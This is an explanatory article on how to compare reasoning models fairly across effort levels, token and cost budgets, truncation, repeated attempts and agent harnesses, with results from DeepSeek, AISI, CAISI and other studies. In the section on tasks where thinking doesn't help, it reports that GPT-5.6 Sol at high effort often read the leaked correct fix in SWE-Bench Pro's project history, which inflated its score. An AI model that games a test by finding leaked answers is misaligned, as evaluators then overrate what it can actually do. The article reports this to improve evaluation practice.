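Gains of this size can reverse a comparison with a proprietary model. DeepSeek reports a score of 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE at max effort. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores 0.2 points higher than that at effort 100 but 8 points lower at effort 25. The effort setting makes little difference to the comparison on GPQA Diamond, where Claude Opus 5 scored 93.4% and the gap between the two models is 2.5 points at one end of the effort scale and 3.8 at the other.

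The average gain of 9.2 points is a poor guide to any single test, because 40 of the roughly 74 points gained across the eight benchmarks came from MathArena Apex. The average gain on the other seven was less than five points.

Part of the reason is that GPQA Diamond left less room to improve. At effort 25, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already answered about 90% of the questions correctly, so it couldn't gain 40 points. But the extra effort also recovered a smaller share of the missing points, an eighth on GPQA Diamond compared with more than half on MathArena Apex. Thinking longer helps with a hard contest problem because the model can try an approach, find the mistake and start again. The remaining science questions may depend on facts the model doesn't have, which longer thinking won't supply.

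Epoch AI found similar variety when it compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on the benchmarks it collects. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the rest improved by more than five points. Scores rose a great deal in mathematics but hardly at all in guessing a photograph's location or writing fiction. Epoch AI suspects that reasoning training works best where a program can check the answer, though it found exceptions and considers the benefit hard to predict for a given test. Benchmarks tend to have checkable answers, so they probably overstate how much thinking helps with ordinary work.

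At effort values of 60 to 80, DeepSeek also reaches most of the accuracy it has at 100, with less than half the tokens. Raising the value to 100 made its work on agent tasks 1.6 to 1.8 times as long but improved results very little. A buyer would reasonably choose a lower value, while a safety evaluator measuring the model's maximum capability would still use 100.

### Tasks where thinking doesn't help

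DeepSeek reports that scores did not fall on any of its eight reasoning benchmarks as effort rose. Scores on agent tasks improve less consistently. DeepSeek's curves show plateaus and dips in most of the harnesses it tried, and *Argo-Bench* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored slightly lower at high effort than at low effort.

Sun and colleagues compared results on individual tasks as well as totals for four proprietary and four open-weight models. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's effort level from high to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, it solved five tasks it had previously failed but failed eight it had previously solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. However, they ran each task only once per level. When they repeated a similar test four times, reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce. The drop is therefore only weak evidence that xhigh harms performance, and there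 is good reason to think that one run per level is too few to tell.

The same study also tested SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. The original test environment included each project's history, which often contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent gain from higher effort may have come from searching more thoroughly for the answer. An evaluator who raises effort for both models could therefore reward the one that is better at finding leaked answers.

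More reasoning effort can also lower scores on social reasoning. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. One benchmark, HiToM, uses stories with deceptive characters and questions about what one character thinks another thinks, up to four levels deep. OpenAI's o3 got 83.8% right at its lowest effort and 69.3% at its highest. On a second benchmark, built from conversations, the non-thinking model outscored the thinking model from the same family in every pair. On a third, which covers a broad range of mental states, the thinking models scored higher.

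Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation is a liability on complex social tasks, but truncated responses are another possible cause of the errors. They capped output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a cap would cut a response off. Stopping Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its HiToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%. Overthinking could explain that gain, but so could many of the original responses running out of space. The models are also old by now. The result is a good reason to test social tasks with thinking turned off, but it is weak evidence for leaving it off.

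Thinking can also change a model's answer when neither answer is clearly right or wrong. Someone who hears "some students passed" usually infers that not all of them did, although "some" is logically compatible with "all". Kou and colleagues kept each model's weights fixed, varied its thinking and recorded which reading it chose. With thinking, 30 of 40 open-weight reasoning models shifted towards the strict logical reading of "some", "or" or both. The everyday reading of "some" became 51 percentage points less common in Qwen3-32B. In GPT-5, it was 21 points less common at high effort than at minimal effort.

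DeepSeek-V4-Pro moved the other way, towards the everyday reading, by 9 points. If a test marks the everyday reading as correct, raising thinking for both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro would therefore shift the gap by about 30 points in DeepSeek's favour, even though the evaluator treated them alike. The gap would shift just as far in GPT-5's favour if the test marked the logical reading as correct.

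The amount of thinking matters here too. After 128 tokens of thinking, Qwen3-8B was 37 points more likely to choose the everyday reading of "some" than with thinking off, but after 1,024 tokens it was 22 points less likely. Thinking mostly improved inferences that depend on context. With thinking on, the same model did 11 points better on figurative language and 17.5 points better at understanding indirect answers. "Language understanding" is therefore too broad a category for deciding whether thinking helps.

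### What stays when thinking is off

The thinking switch doesn't fully control whether a model thinks, so an evaluator who responds to results like these by turning it off for both models may still not put them on the same footing.

Many models without a thinking mode, or with it turned off, reason in the visible answer instead. *Disable "Thinking," Still Get Thousands of Tokens* (Marie, 2026) describes "Instruct" models, which developers market as answering directly, producing thousands of tokens of false starts and self-questioning on contest problems. A later Instruct version of the small open-weight model Qwen3 4B scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME than the first version had with thinking off. Marie found that the length of this unlabelled reasoning varies widely between models. Two scores marked "non-thinking" may therefore reflect different amounts of reasoning.

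Agents can also make up for less reasoning by taking more steps. Sun and colleagues looked at tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5.6 Sol, solved at every effort level. On these tasks, the agent called the model an average of 21.5 times with reasoning off and 5.4 times at low effort. Solving them cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off.

Restricting the answer's format can close this gap. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) tested whether 18 proprietary and open-weight models would pick unlawful questions for job interviews. The study suppressed thinking by setting Qwen's effort to "none" and limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to a single token. The models also had to return only the numbers of 25 questions from a list, which left little room to reason in the answer. A mathematics test that lets models show their working still allows them to reason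 in the answer when thinking is turned off.

A model that has had reasoning training keeps the effects of that training even when it answers without thinking first. Almost a year after the release of o1, Epoch AI tried to estimate the size of these effects by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the second is the first with reasoning training added. Its central estimate was that the older model's initial training would have needed about ten times as much computation to match the newer model's scores on science and mathematics tests with extended thinking on. Roughly half of the improvement was already present with extended thinking off. Because these factors multiply, an even split of the tenfold gain means that the training and the extra thinking each contributed a little over threefold.

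This is a rough figure, and Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. The assumption about the two models may be wrong, and other improvements in training may be mixed in. The split is also imprecise because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off. Turning it on increased output another 10 to 20 times, and a different thinking budget would have changed the split. Still, if anything like half of the benefit remains with thinking off, turning it off for both models doesn't recreate a comparison from before reasoning models existed, because the model with more reasoning training keeps much of its advantage.

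### Checking that the model thought

In the opposite failure, a model runs at maximum effort but doesn't think. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for one-letter answers to 18 two-option dilemmas. They ran each dilemma 40 times at every effort level and left the separate thinking setting at its default, which for this model is adaptive thinking.

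| Effort level | Responses with any thinking | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 of 720 | 0% |
| Medium | 0 of 720 | 0% |
| High | 24 of 720 | 3.3% |
| Xhigh | 81 of 720 | 11.2% |
| Max | 157 of 720 | 21.8% |

The model thought more often at higher effort levels, so the effort setting was reaching it. But nearly four in five answers at max effort still involved no thinking, and the model's choices barely changed between levels. A report that labeled those answers "Claude Opus 5, max effort" would mostly be describing how the model answers without thinking.

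Models are probably more likely to answer quickly when asked for a single letter than on most tests. Even so, it was hard to predict how often they would think. In another run, with the dilemmas in Korean and thinking explicitly requested, the same model thought on 68.3% of prompts at maximum effort. Language had the opposite effect on the older Claude Opus 4.8, which thought on 78% of the English prompts and 21% of the Korean ones. Only a fixed token budget removed the uncertainty. Claude Haiku 4.5, which still accepts one, thought on all 720 prompts.

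Whether skipped thinking is a fault depends on the matching rule. In a comparison at default settings, skipped thinking is part of the result, because a customer would get the same quick answers. In a best-effort comparison, it can understate what the model can do, so the evaluator should request thinking explicitly or set a fixed thinking budget where the model allows one. Whichever rule applies, the evaluator needs to count thinking tokens, because a setting can also get lost before it reaches the model, as happened to gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock.

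Token counts are not directly comparable across providers, because OpenAI includes thinking tokens in its total for a response while xAI reports them separately. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* reports one xAI response with 308 tokens in the main count and 3,853 thinking tokens listed separately. Someone who read only the first number would wrongly conclude that the model had done little thinking.

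Turning thinking on can also force a change in temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Evaluators often set it to 0, which makes a model pick the most likely token each time and keeps results fairly stable. Nghiem and colleagues used 0 in their main test, with thinking suppressed, but many current thinking models don't support it. In the Wikipedia game, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash all rejected or ignored the temperature setting, and a model could win a game on one run and lose the same game on the next.

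An evaluator who compares thinking off at temperature 0 with thinking on at the developer's default therefore changes both the thinking mode and the temperature. The temperature change often has little effect. When Nghiem and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 0.7, most of the 18 models picked unlawful questions about as often as before. But GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5 9B picked them 3 to 4 percentage points more often in several conditions, which is enough to matter in a close comparison. The evaluator can address this by running both conditions at the temperature the thinking mode uses and repeating each.

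### Choosing the level

These problems suggest doing some work before the main test:

1. List the levels each model has, and find out from the documentation which names lead to the same setting. Save any error message about a rejected setting with the results.
2. Run every level, including off, on a pilot set of tasks that won't appear in the main test. Use the same prompt and, where the models allow it, the same temperature. Give each task several attempts.
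3. For each level, record the score, the number of thinking tokens, the length of the visible answer and the share of responses with any thinking. If low and max produce equally long reasoning, the setting is probably not reaching the model. If answers run to thousands of tokens with thinking off, the model is reasoning in the answer.
4. Fix any fault, repeat the affected runs and then choose a level for each model by the matching rule.

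The fourth step gives different settings under different rules.

| Matching rule | Level to choose |
|---|---|
| Same settings | Thinking off for both, or the same token limit for both. A shared effort word doesn't count as the same setting. |
| Same budget | For each model, the best-scoring level whose measured use stays within the limit. |
| Best effort | For each model, the best-scoring level in the pilot, even if it is below the maximum. |
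| Defaults | Whatever the developer has set, with a record of how much thinking it produced. |

The right effort levels can look unfair because their labels differ. If a pilot gave the scores in *Argo-Bench*, a best-effort comparison would run GPT-6 Sol at extra-high and Qwen 3.8 Max at medium. Raising Qwen to high to make the labels closer would lower its score by almost two points.

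## Setting the limits on tokens, money and time

Models run at the same effort label may use different numbers of tokens, so an evaluator who wants to match resources has to measure resource use and limit it on each attempt. Even a best-effort test needs a limit, because an agent that gets stuck may never stop on its own.

### What to count

The limit can be in any of several units, and the choice can decide which model runs out first.

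| Unit | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Reasoning before the answer | Misses reasoning in the visible answer, and some providers' counts are unreliable |
| Output tokens | Everything the model writes, including thinking | Ignores what the model reads |
| Total tokens | Output plus everything the model reads, counted again on every call | Re-read text makes up nearly all of the count in long tasks |
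| Weighted tokens | Output and input, with less weight on input | The weights suit some price lists better than others |
| Dollars | The bill | Prices change, and one open-weight model can have several |
| Wall-clock time | Hours from start to finish | Depends on the server, and says little about agents working in parallel |
| Turns | Calls to the model | One turn may contain ten tokens or 50,000 |

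Output tokens are the most practical unit for single questions, because providers usually bill for them even when they hide the reasoning. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, a mid-2025 study by Nous Research, which develops open-weight models, compared the length of the text each model returned with the number of tokens billed. Open-weight models returned 3 to 3.4 characters per token, which is normal for ordinary text. OpenAI's models and most of Anthropic's returned about 0.3, so users saw only a summary of the reasoning. The separate count of thinking tokens for Claude models sometimes covered only that summary.

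Two models can write the same number of tokens but use different amounts of computation. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter it uses. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) refines this rule. By the basic rule, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs roughly 32 billion operations for each token it writes, because it uses 16 billion of its parameters per token. Outsiders can't do this calculation for a closed model whose size is secret.

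Turn limits are simple, but they penalize models that work in small steps. GPT-5.6 Luna took about four times as many turns to solve the same tasks with reasoning off as it did at low effort, so a tight turn limit would hurt it most with reasoning off.

Wall-clock time depends on how busy the server is. DeepSeek reduces this effect in training by converting token counts into time at fixed rates and adding the measured time that tools take. An evaluator could do the same.

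Dollar costs can be incomplete. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of 26 models at list prices, but OpenAI had published no price for re-read text in the GPT-5.6 family. They counted this text as free, although it made up more than four-fifths of those runs, so their costs for these models are minimums.

### Weighted tokens

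Re-read text matters so much because a language model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness sends the whole conversation again on every turn. If an agent takes 40 turns and its context grows steadily from almost nothing to 300,000 tokens, it reads an average of 150,000 tokens per turn, or 6 million in all.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives such tokens a low weight. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluates an open-weight model from a Chinese company, uses this formula:

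weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Unique input counts each piece of text once, and total input counts it every time the model reads it. An input token therefore counts as 0.25 of an output token the first time it is read (0.23 + 0.02) and as 0.02 each time after that. Commercial prices generally follow the same pattern, with output the most expensive and re-read text the cheapest.

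Suppose the invented 40-turn agent also writes 40,000 tokens.

| Part | Tokens | Weight | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 40,000 | 100% | 40,000 |
| Unique input | 300,000 | 23% | 69,000 |
| Total input | 6,000,000 | 2% | 120,000 |
| Sum | | | 229,000 |

The raw count is 6,040,000 tokens, because total input already includes the first reading of the unique input. That is 26 times the weighted count. If the agent wrote another 40,000 tokens of reasoning and the harness did not send them back, the raw count would rise by less than 1% and the weighted count by 17%. A raw limit therefore mainly restricts how long an agent can keep working, while a weighted limit also restricts how much reasoning it can write.

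CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, and this run would use less than half of that limit. A limit of 2.5 million raw tokens would stop the same run at about turn 26 of 40, even though the number is five times as large.

CAISI notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in token budget, prompt and harness. It measured 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 87.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. These scores can be compared with each other, but if either is compared with another evaluator's score for the other model, a difference in token budget could explain part of the gap.

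### Do open-weight models use more tokens?

Nous Research tested models on five trivial questions, six maths problems and a set of logic puzzles, and compared each model's token use with that of the most token-efficient closed models. Open-weight models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones. The gap was widest on trivial questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?", where most open-weight models used about four times as many and Mistral's Magistral models used up to ten times as many. It was smaller on the maths problems and smallest on the logic puzzles.

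OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was an exception, averaging 268 thinking tokens on a contest problem about apple trees, compared with 3,104 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Since an open-weight model can be as brief as a closed one, the difference between the groups seems to come from how developers train their models.

The study used only about 20 prompts, and its models are now old. A newer comparison, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), found a smaller and less regular gap. It introduced HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems, most of them unsolved, and ran these models at their highest effort levels.

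| Model | Average output tokens | Problems solved | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (proprietary) | 22,200 | 3 | 0.8 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (proprietary) | 37,100 | 13 | 0.3 million |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (proprietary) | 40,600 | 8 | 0.6 million |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 48,400 | 3 | 1.8 million |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 58,900 | 1 | 6.7 million |
| GLM 5.1 (open-weight) | 61,300 | 2 | 3.5 million |
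| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 61,800 | 3 | 2.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (proprietary) | 80,300 | 3 | 3.0 million |

The four open-weight models averaged 28% more output than the four proprietary ones, but Claude Opus 4.6, a proprietary model, produced the most. The open-weight models had a limit of 128,000 tokens, which may have lowered their averages.

Differences in the last column reflect the models' ability more than their brevity. GPT-5.6 Sol used less than a fifth as many tokens per solved problem as Kimi K3, mainly because it solved four times as many problems.

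Failures also raise a model's average token use. On HorizonMath, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 24,700 tokens when it was right and 63,000 when it was wrong, and the other models showed the same pattern. Prucs and colleagues ran 19 open models on five easier maths and science tests and found that 97% of the models they evaluated used more computation on wrong answers. A weaker model can therefore look wordy because it fails more often. Failures don't explain Nous Research's results on trivial questions, though, because every model answered those correctly.

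Models with similar scores can also differ greatly in token use within each group. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 25 proprietary and open-weight models on a reasoning benchmark and found that models of similar accuracy could use very different numbers of tokens. An evaluator should measure token use on the actual test, because the label "open-weight" is a poor predictor of it. If an open-weight model uses more tokens than a proprietary one, it will reach the same token limit first, but the same dollar limit may favour it because its tokens cost less.

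### Answers that run out of room

When a model reaches its limit in the middle of its reasoning, which evaluators call truncation, it often leaves no answer to mark. Jiang and Zhai gave the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B a limit of 24,000 tokens for each of their questions about people in a line.

| Result | Original wording | Reworded version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among finished answers | 100.0% | 99.6% |
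| Correct among all questions | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| Share finished, calculated from these | 87.0% | 79.4% |

The three rows are linked by a simple formula, as long as unfinished answers count as wrong:

score on all questions = share finished × accuracy among finished answers

The 87.0% alone doesn't show that almost all of the model's failures were unfinished answers rather than wrong ones. A larger limit might have turned many of them into correct answers.

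Accuracy among finished answers can be just as misleading, because a model is more likely to finish easier questions. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. Model C finishes them all and gets all the easy ones and 24 hard ones right. Model D gets all the easy ones right but runs out of tokens on every hard one. Counting only finished answers leaves the hard questions out of D's score but not C's, so D leads by 100% to 84%. On the whole test, C leads by 84% to 60%.

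A reader who sees both the score on all questions and the share finished can tell that D is accurate but slow. A buyer who must work within that limit should use the score on all questions. Anyone who wants to know whether D can solve the hard questions needs to run it again with a higher limit. A provider's own output cap can also truncate answers, even if the evaluator has set a generous limit.

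Truncation can lower an agent's score even more. Garg and colleagues used CTI-REALM, a defensive security test in which agents write rules for detecting intrusions. An agent that reaches the published limit of 70 messages scores zero on every stage of the task, including those it has already completed. The open-weight model DeepSeek-v4-flash reached this limit on 12 of 50 tasks and scored 0.51 out of 1. With a higher limit, it finished every task and scored 0.62.

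### How far a larger budget moves results

Large budgets used to make less difference to agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, found that all the models it studied did better with more tokens, but most stopped improving long before they reached their token limits.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found that newer models gain more from larger token budgets than older ones do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes joint tests with the security company Irregular on models from November 2025 and earlier. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled.

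Suppose a newer model gains four points each time the token limit doubles, and an older one gains one. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, about 4.3 doublings, would add about 17 points to the newer model's score and 4 to the older one's, widening the gap between them by 13. A low limit can therefore make two models look more alike than they are.

AISI still caps models at 2.5 million tokens when tracking progress. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, but it keeps results comparable over time. Without it, recent models succeed so often that the tasks can no longer measure them. For example, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt even with the cap, and when the cap was removed it solved the sixth every time too.

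AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight and closed models by giving each model five attempts at 70 tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. To check whether the limit mattered, AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each. The open-weight models still performed like the same closed models, which is good evidence that AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag on these tasks does not depend on the lower limit.

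Longer tasks may need even larger token budgets. In a paper on multi-step simulated attacks, AISI found gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and performance had not levelled off.

Raising the token limit made an even larger difference in a study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks to measure models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which the model succeeds half the time. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

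Some of that increase may come from giving the model a second try rather than a larger budget. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, says the researchers got the higher figure by rerunning the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, with more tokens. If a model has an even chance of solving each task on each try, rerunning only its failures with the same budget would raise its success rate from 50% to 75%.

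In tests by Garg and colleagues, the open-weight model GLM-5.3-flash reached the 250-message limit on two tasks. When they raised the limit to 500 and reran those tasks, it finished them in 91 and 60 messages, so a second try would have been enough without the higher limit.

Either running every task again with 10 million tokens or running the failures again at both limits and comparing the results would remove this advantage. Until then, the 10.5-hour figure shouldn't be compared with a rival model's horizon from a single try at 2 million tokens.

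### More attempts, votes and teams

An evaluator can also spend a budget on several shorter attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 30% and five attempts, that is 83%. The higher figure is useful if there is a way to identify the successful attempt, such as the automatic tests available for some software. A person who gets five conflicting answers and can't check them doesn't have an 83% chance of picking the right one.

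Voting does not need a checker, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, adding more votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

Evaluators also can't work out the benefit of repeated attempts from an average score. In the invented example of models A and B, the open-weight model B scores 72% and costs 8 cents per question, so 50 cents buys six attempts. If B has a 72% chance of solving each question on every attempt, at least one of the six will almost always be right. But if B always solves the same 72% of the questions and never solves the others, six attempts still give 72%. Real tests probably fall between these two cases, so the evaluator has to run the attempts to measure the benefit.

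In DeepSeek's team mode, a lead agent gives parts of a job to other agents, which work on the same code and use the budget in parallel. DeepSeek tested this with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 172 tasks from ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, and counted an attempt as successful if it scored at least 95% on hidden tests. With a one-hour deadline, the single agent succeeded in 12.8% of attempts and the team in 13.6%. With longer deadlines, the single agent reached 20.4%, and the team reached its best result, 30.0%, at eight hours.

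But a deadline doesn't limit tokens, and four agents working for eight hours can use about four times as many as one. The ten-point lead therefore fairly measures what a team adds when a program is due in eight hours, but not what it adds for the same money. DeepSeek also calls the results preliminary, and it compared its best team setup so far with its best single-agent result.

Mixing single-agent and team results could reverse a comparison with a proprietary model. In DeepSeek's main results, a single DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agent scores 20.3% on ProgramBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores 23.0% at max effort. Using the DeepSeek team's score of 30.0% instead would put DeepSeek's model seven points ahead, although the team's smaller set of tasks might account for some of that lead. GPT-5.6 Sol also has a setting that uses subagents, so a fair comparison would use teams for both models or for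 neither.

### What a run costs

AISI's estimates show how much models can differ in cost under the same token limit. It estimated the cost of a 100-million-token run on a 32-step simulated exercise and, separately, the cost of each shorter task that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | 100-million-token run | Each task both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (proprietary) | about $85 | $15.17 |
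| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | about $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (proprietary) | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

These estimates use the developers' own prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. The last column covers only tasks that both models solved every time, so it leaves out the cost of failed attempts. DeepSeek V4-Pro was very cheap per run but made less progress in the long exercise than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

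Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Here is an invented example with 100 attempts at each limit:

| Limit per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $95 | 10 | $9.50 |
| $5 | $335 | 50 | $6.70 |
| $20 | $985 | 60 | $16.42 |

With a $1 limit, most attempts stop before they can succeed, and with a $20 limit, most of the extra money goes to attempts that fail anyway. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise in real tests, and AISI recommends using the lowest point as a guide to how much to spend. That is good advice for a buyer, but a safety evaluator trying to find the most a model can do would still need the $20 limit, because ten of the successes occur only at that limit.

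AISI's runs, each with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost about $4,800 per model. That's affordable for a government institute but perhaps not for a volunteer.

### Drawing score against cost

Testing at a single limit gives one point for each model. To draw a curve, an evaluator runs each model at several limits or effort levels and plots the score against the average cost per task, including the cost of failed attempts. A logarithmic scale works well for cost because it gives each doubling the same width. Error bars help readers judge whether a gap between the curves could be due to chance.

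Evaluators can estimate scores at many budgets from one long agent run, because the log records how much of the budget the agent had used when it succeeded. But this may underestimate scores at small budgets, because an agent that knows its budget is small might work differently from the start.

The configurations worth considering are those on the Pareto frontier. A configuration is on it if no other scores at least as well for less, or better for the same cost. With the message limit relaxed, Garg and colleagues' results include these:

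| Model | Score | Cost of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-flash (open-weight) | 0.74 | $2 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0.72 | $32 |
| Claude Opus 5 (proprietary) | 0.69 | $50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (proprietary) | 0.68 | at least $9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (proprietary) | 0.55 | at least $0.28 |

Of these five, GLM-5.3-flash and probably GPT-5.6 Luna are on the frontier. The top scores are too close to rank with confidence. GLM-5.3-flash's 0.74 includes second tries at two tasks, and a separate run of all 50 tasks scored 0.70. The difference in cost is much more certain, because Claude Opus 5 cost about 30 times as much as GLM-5.3-flash for a similar score.

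HorizonMath plotted problems solved against output tokens, and only proprietary models were on the frontier. The tasks are very different, but measuring tokens rather than money also matters, because an open-weight model can write long answers and still be cheap.

The shape of a curve also depends on the task. Prucs and colleagues found that scores rose quickly with computation and then levelled off, sooner on school word problems than on contest maths. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which analysed 151 runs on seven benchmarks, found that extra reasoning tokens helped more on step-by-step inference than on recall or on tests where models already scored near the top. A curve from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the right budget for another.

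If one model's curve is clearly above the other's at every cost tested, that model is the better choice throughout the range. If the curves cross, neither model is better overall. The evaluator should report roughly where they cross and which model leads on each side, and treat the models as tied wherever the error bars overlap heavily.

The budget at which B overtakes A also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or dollars. In the invented example, the proprietary model A leads by eight points at 20,000 thinking tokens per question, and B leads by two at 60,000. If scores change linearly between those budgets, the models tie at about 50,000 tokens. In dollars, B scores 84 for 24 cents, which is more than A scores for $1.50, so B leads at every budget from 24 cents to $1.50.

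Curves can also overlap at first and separate later. In AISI's 32-step exercise, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A test with a smaller budget could have ended before that point and made the two models look equal.

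## Choosing the prompt, tools and agent harness

The agent harness assembles the input for every model call, and it can leave out information the model would have used, including the model's own earlier reasoning. Two models can therefore both have thinking on while only one has its earlier reasoning in the input for the next step.

### One turn of an agent

Suppose an agent has to fix a program that prints every date a day early. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) describes the work a harness does around each call to the model. In this example, a turn might go like this:

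1. The harness builds a prompt from the task description, its own general instructions, a list of tools and the record of earlier turns.
2. The model thinks, then asks to search the project for the code that formats dates.
3. The harness sorts the reply into one of three kinds: a tool request, a final answer or garbled text. If the model misspelled the tool's name, one harness might return an error message and let it try again, while another might end the attempt.
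4. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the record, perhaps after shortening them.
5. If the record has grown too long, the harness deletes the oldest part or replaces it with a summary.
6. The harness starts another turn, or stops because the model has submitted its work or reached a limit.

Harnesses differ in their tools and rules. The small harness mini-SWE offers only a command line, requires the model to use it on every turn, and stops when the model writes a submission marker. A model that fixed the bug but never wrote the marker would keep going until it ran out of turns. DeepSeek's own harness has a Standard mode with 26 tools, including web search.

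Extra tools also change what a test measures. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which GPT-6 Astra could execute code while it played puzzle games. The model wrote programs to read the board, search for moves and plan routes. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players used for comparison had no such tools. Its testing policy is to leave extra tools off by default and declare any that it turns on.

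### How much the wording of a prompt matters

Even a multiple-choice test such as GPQA Diamond has no standard prompt or temperature. Epoch AI compared how four software libraries run it. One ends its prompt with "Let's think step by step" and sets the temperature to 0. Two ask for the letter of the answer on the last line and use a temperature of 0.5, but only one of them also asks for step-by-step thinking. The fourth asks only for the letter and uses a temperature of 1.

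These differences had little effect on gpt-oss. Its scores varied by six points across prompts and temperatures, about as much as they did between repeated runs of a single setup. The usual margin of error for a model with a true accuracy of 77% is about six points either way on 198 questions. That could easily hide an effect of two or three points, so the result rules out only a large effect, and only for this model on this test.

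CAISI found a larger effect when it tested the open-weight GLM-5.2 on three sets of high-school competition problems. It used a prompt from Z.ai, the model's developer, that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI reports that scores were 5% to 10% lower without this prompt.

That is more than the differences between the five models in CAISI's results, which all scored within four points of one another on each of the three tests. If GLM-5.2 had lost even five points, it would have come last on all three, behind models that it matched or beat.

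CAISI doesn't explain why the prompt helped. Asking for an explanation might have led the model to check its work, or the "Exact Answer" line might have made correct answers easier for the grader to find. An evaluator can tell which by reading a sample of the answers marked wrong. If many of them contain the right number in an unexpected place, the grader is missing correct answers, and asking every model for a clearer answer format would fix the problem. If the answers really are wrong, the prompt is improving the model's work, and the other models should get their developers' recommended prompts too.

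### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in eight harness configurations

DeepSeek ran the same weights on two programming tests in eight configurations that differed only in the harness. Every run used maximum effort, the same sampling settings and a limit of 500 turns.

| Harness | What the model can use | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE | Command line only | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | Command line only | 72.6% | 90.6% |
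| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 26 tools | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | Anthropic's own set of tools | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | Programs that call 24 tools | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | File, command-line and search tools | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | OpenAI's tools, with adapted definitions | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | File and command-line tools, and delegation | 65.5% | 85.0% |

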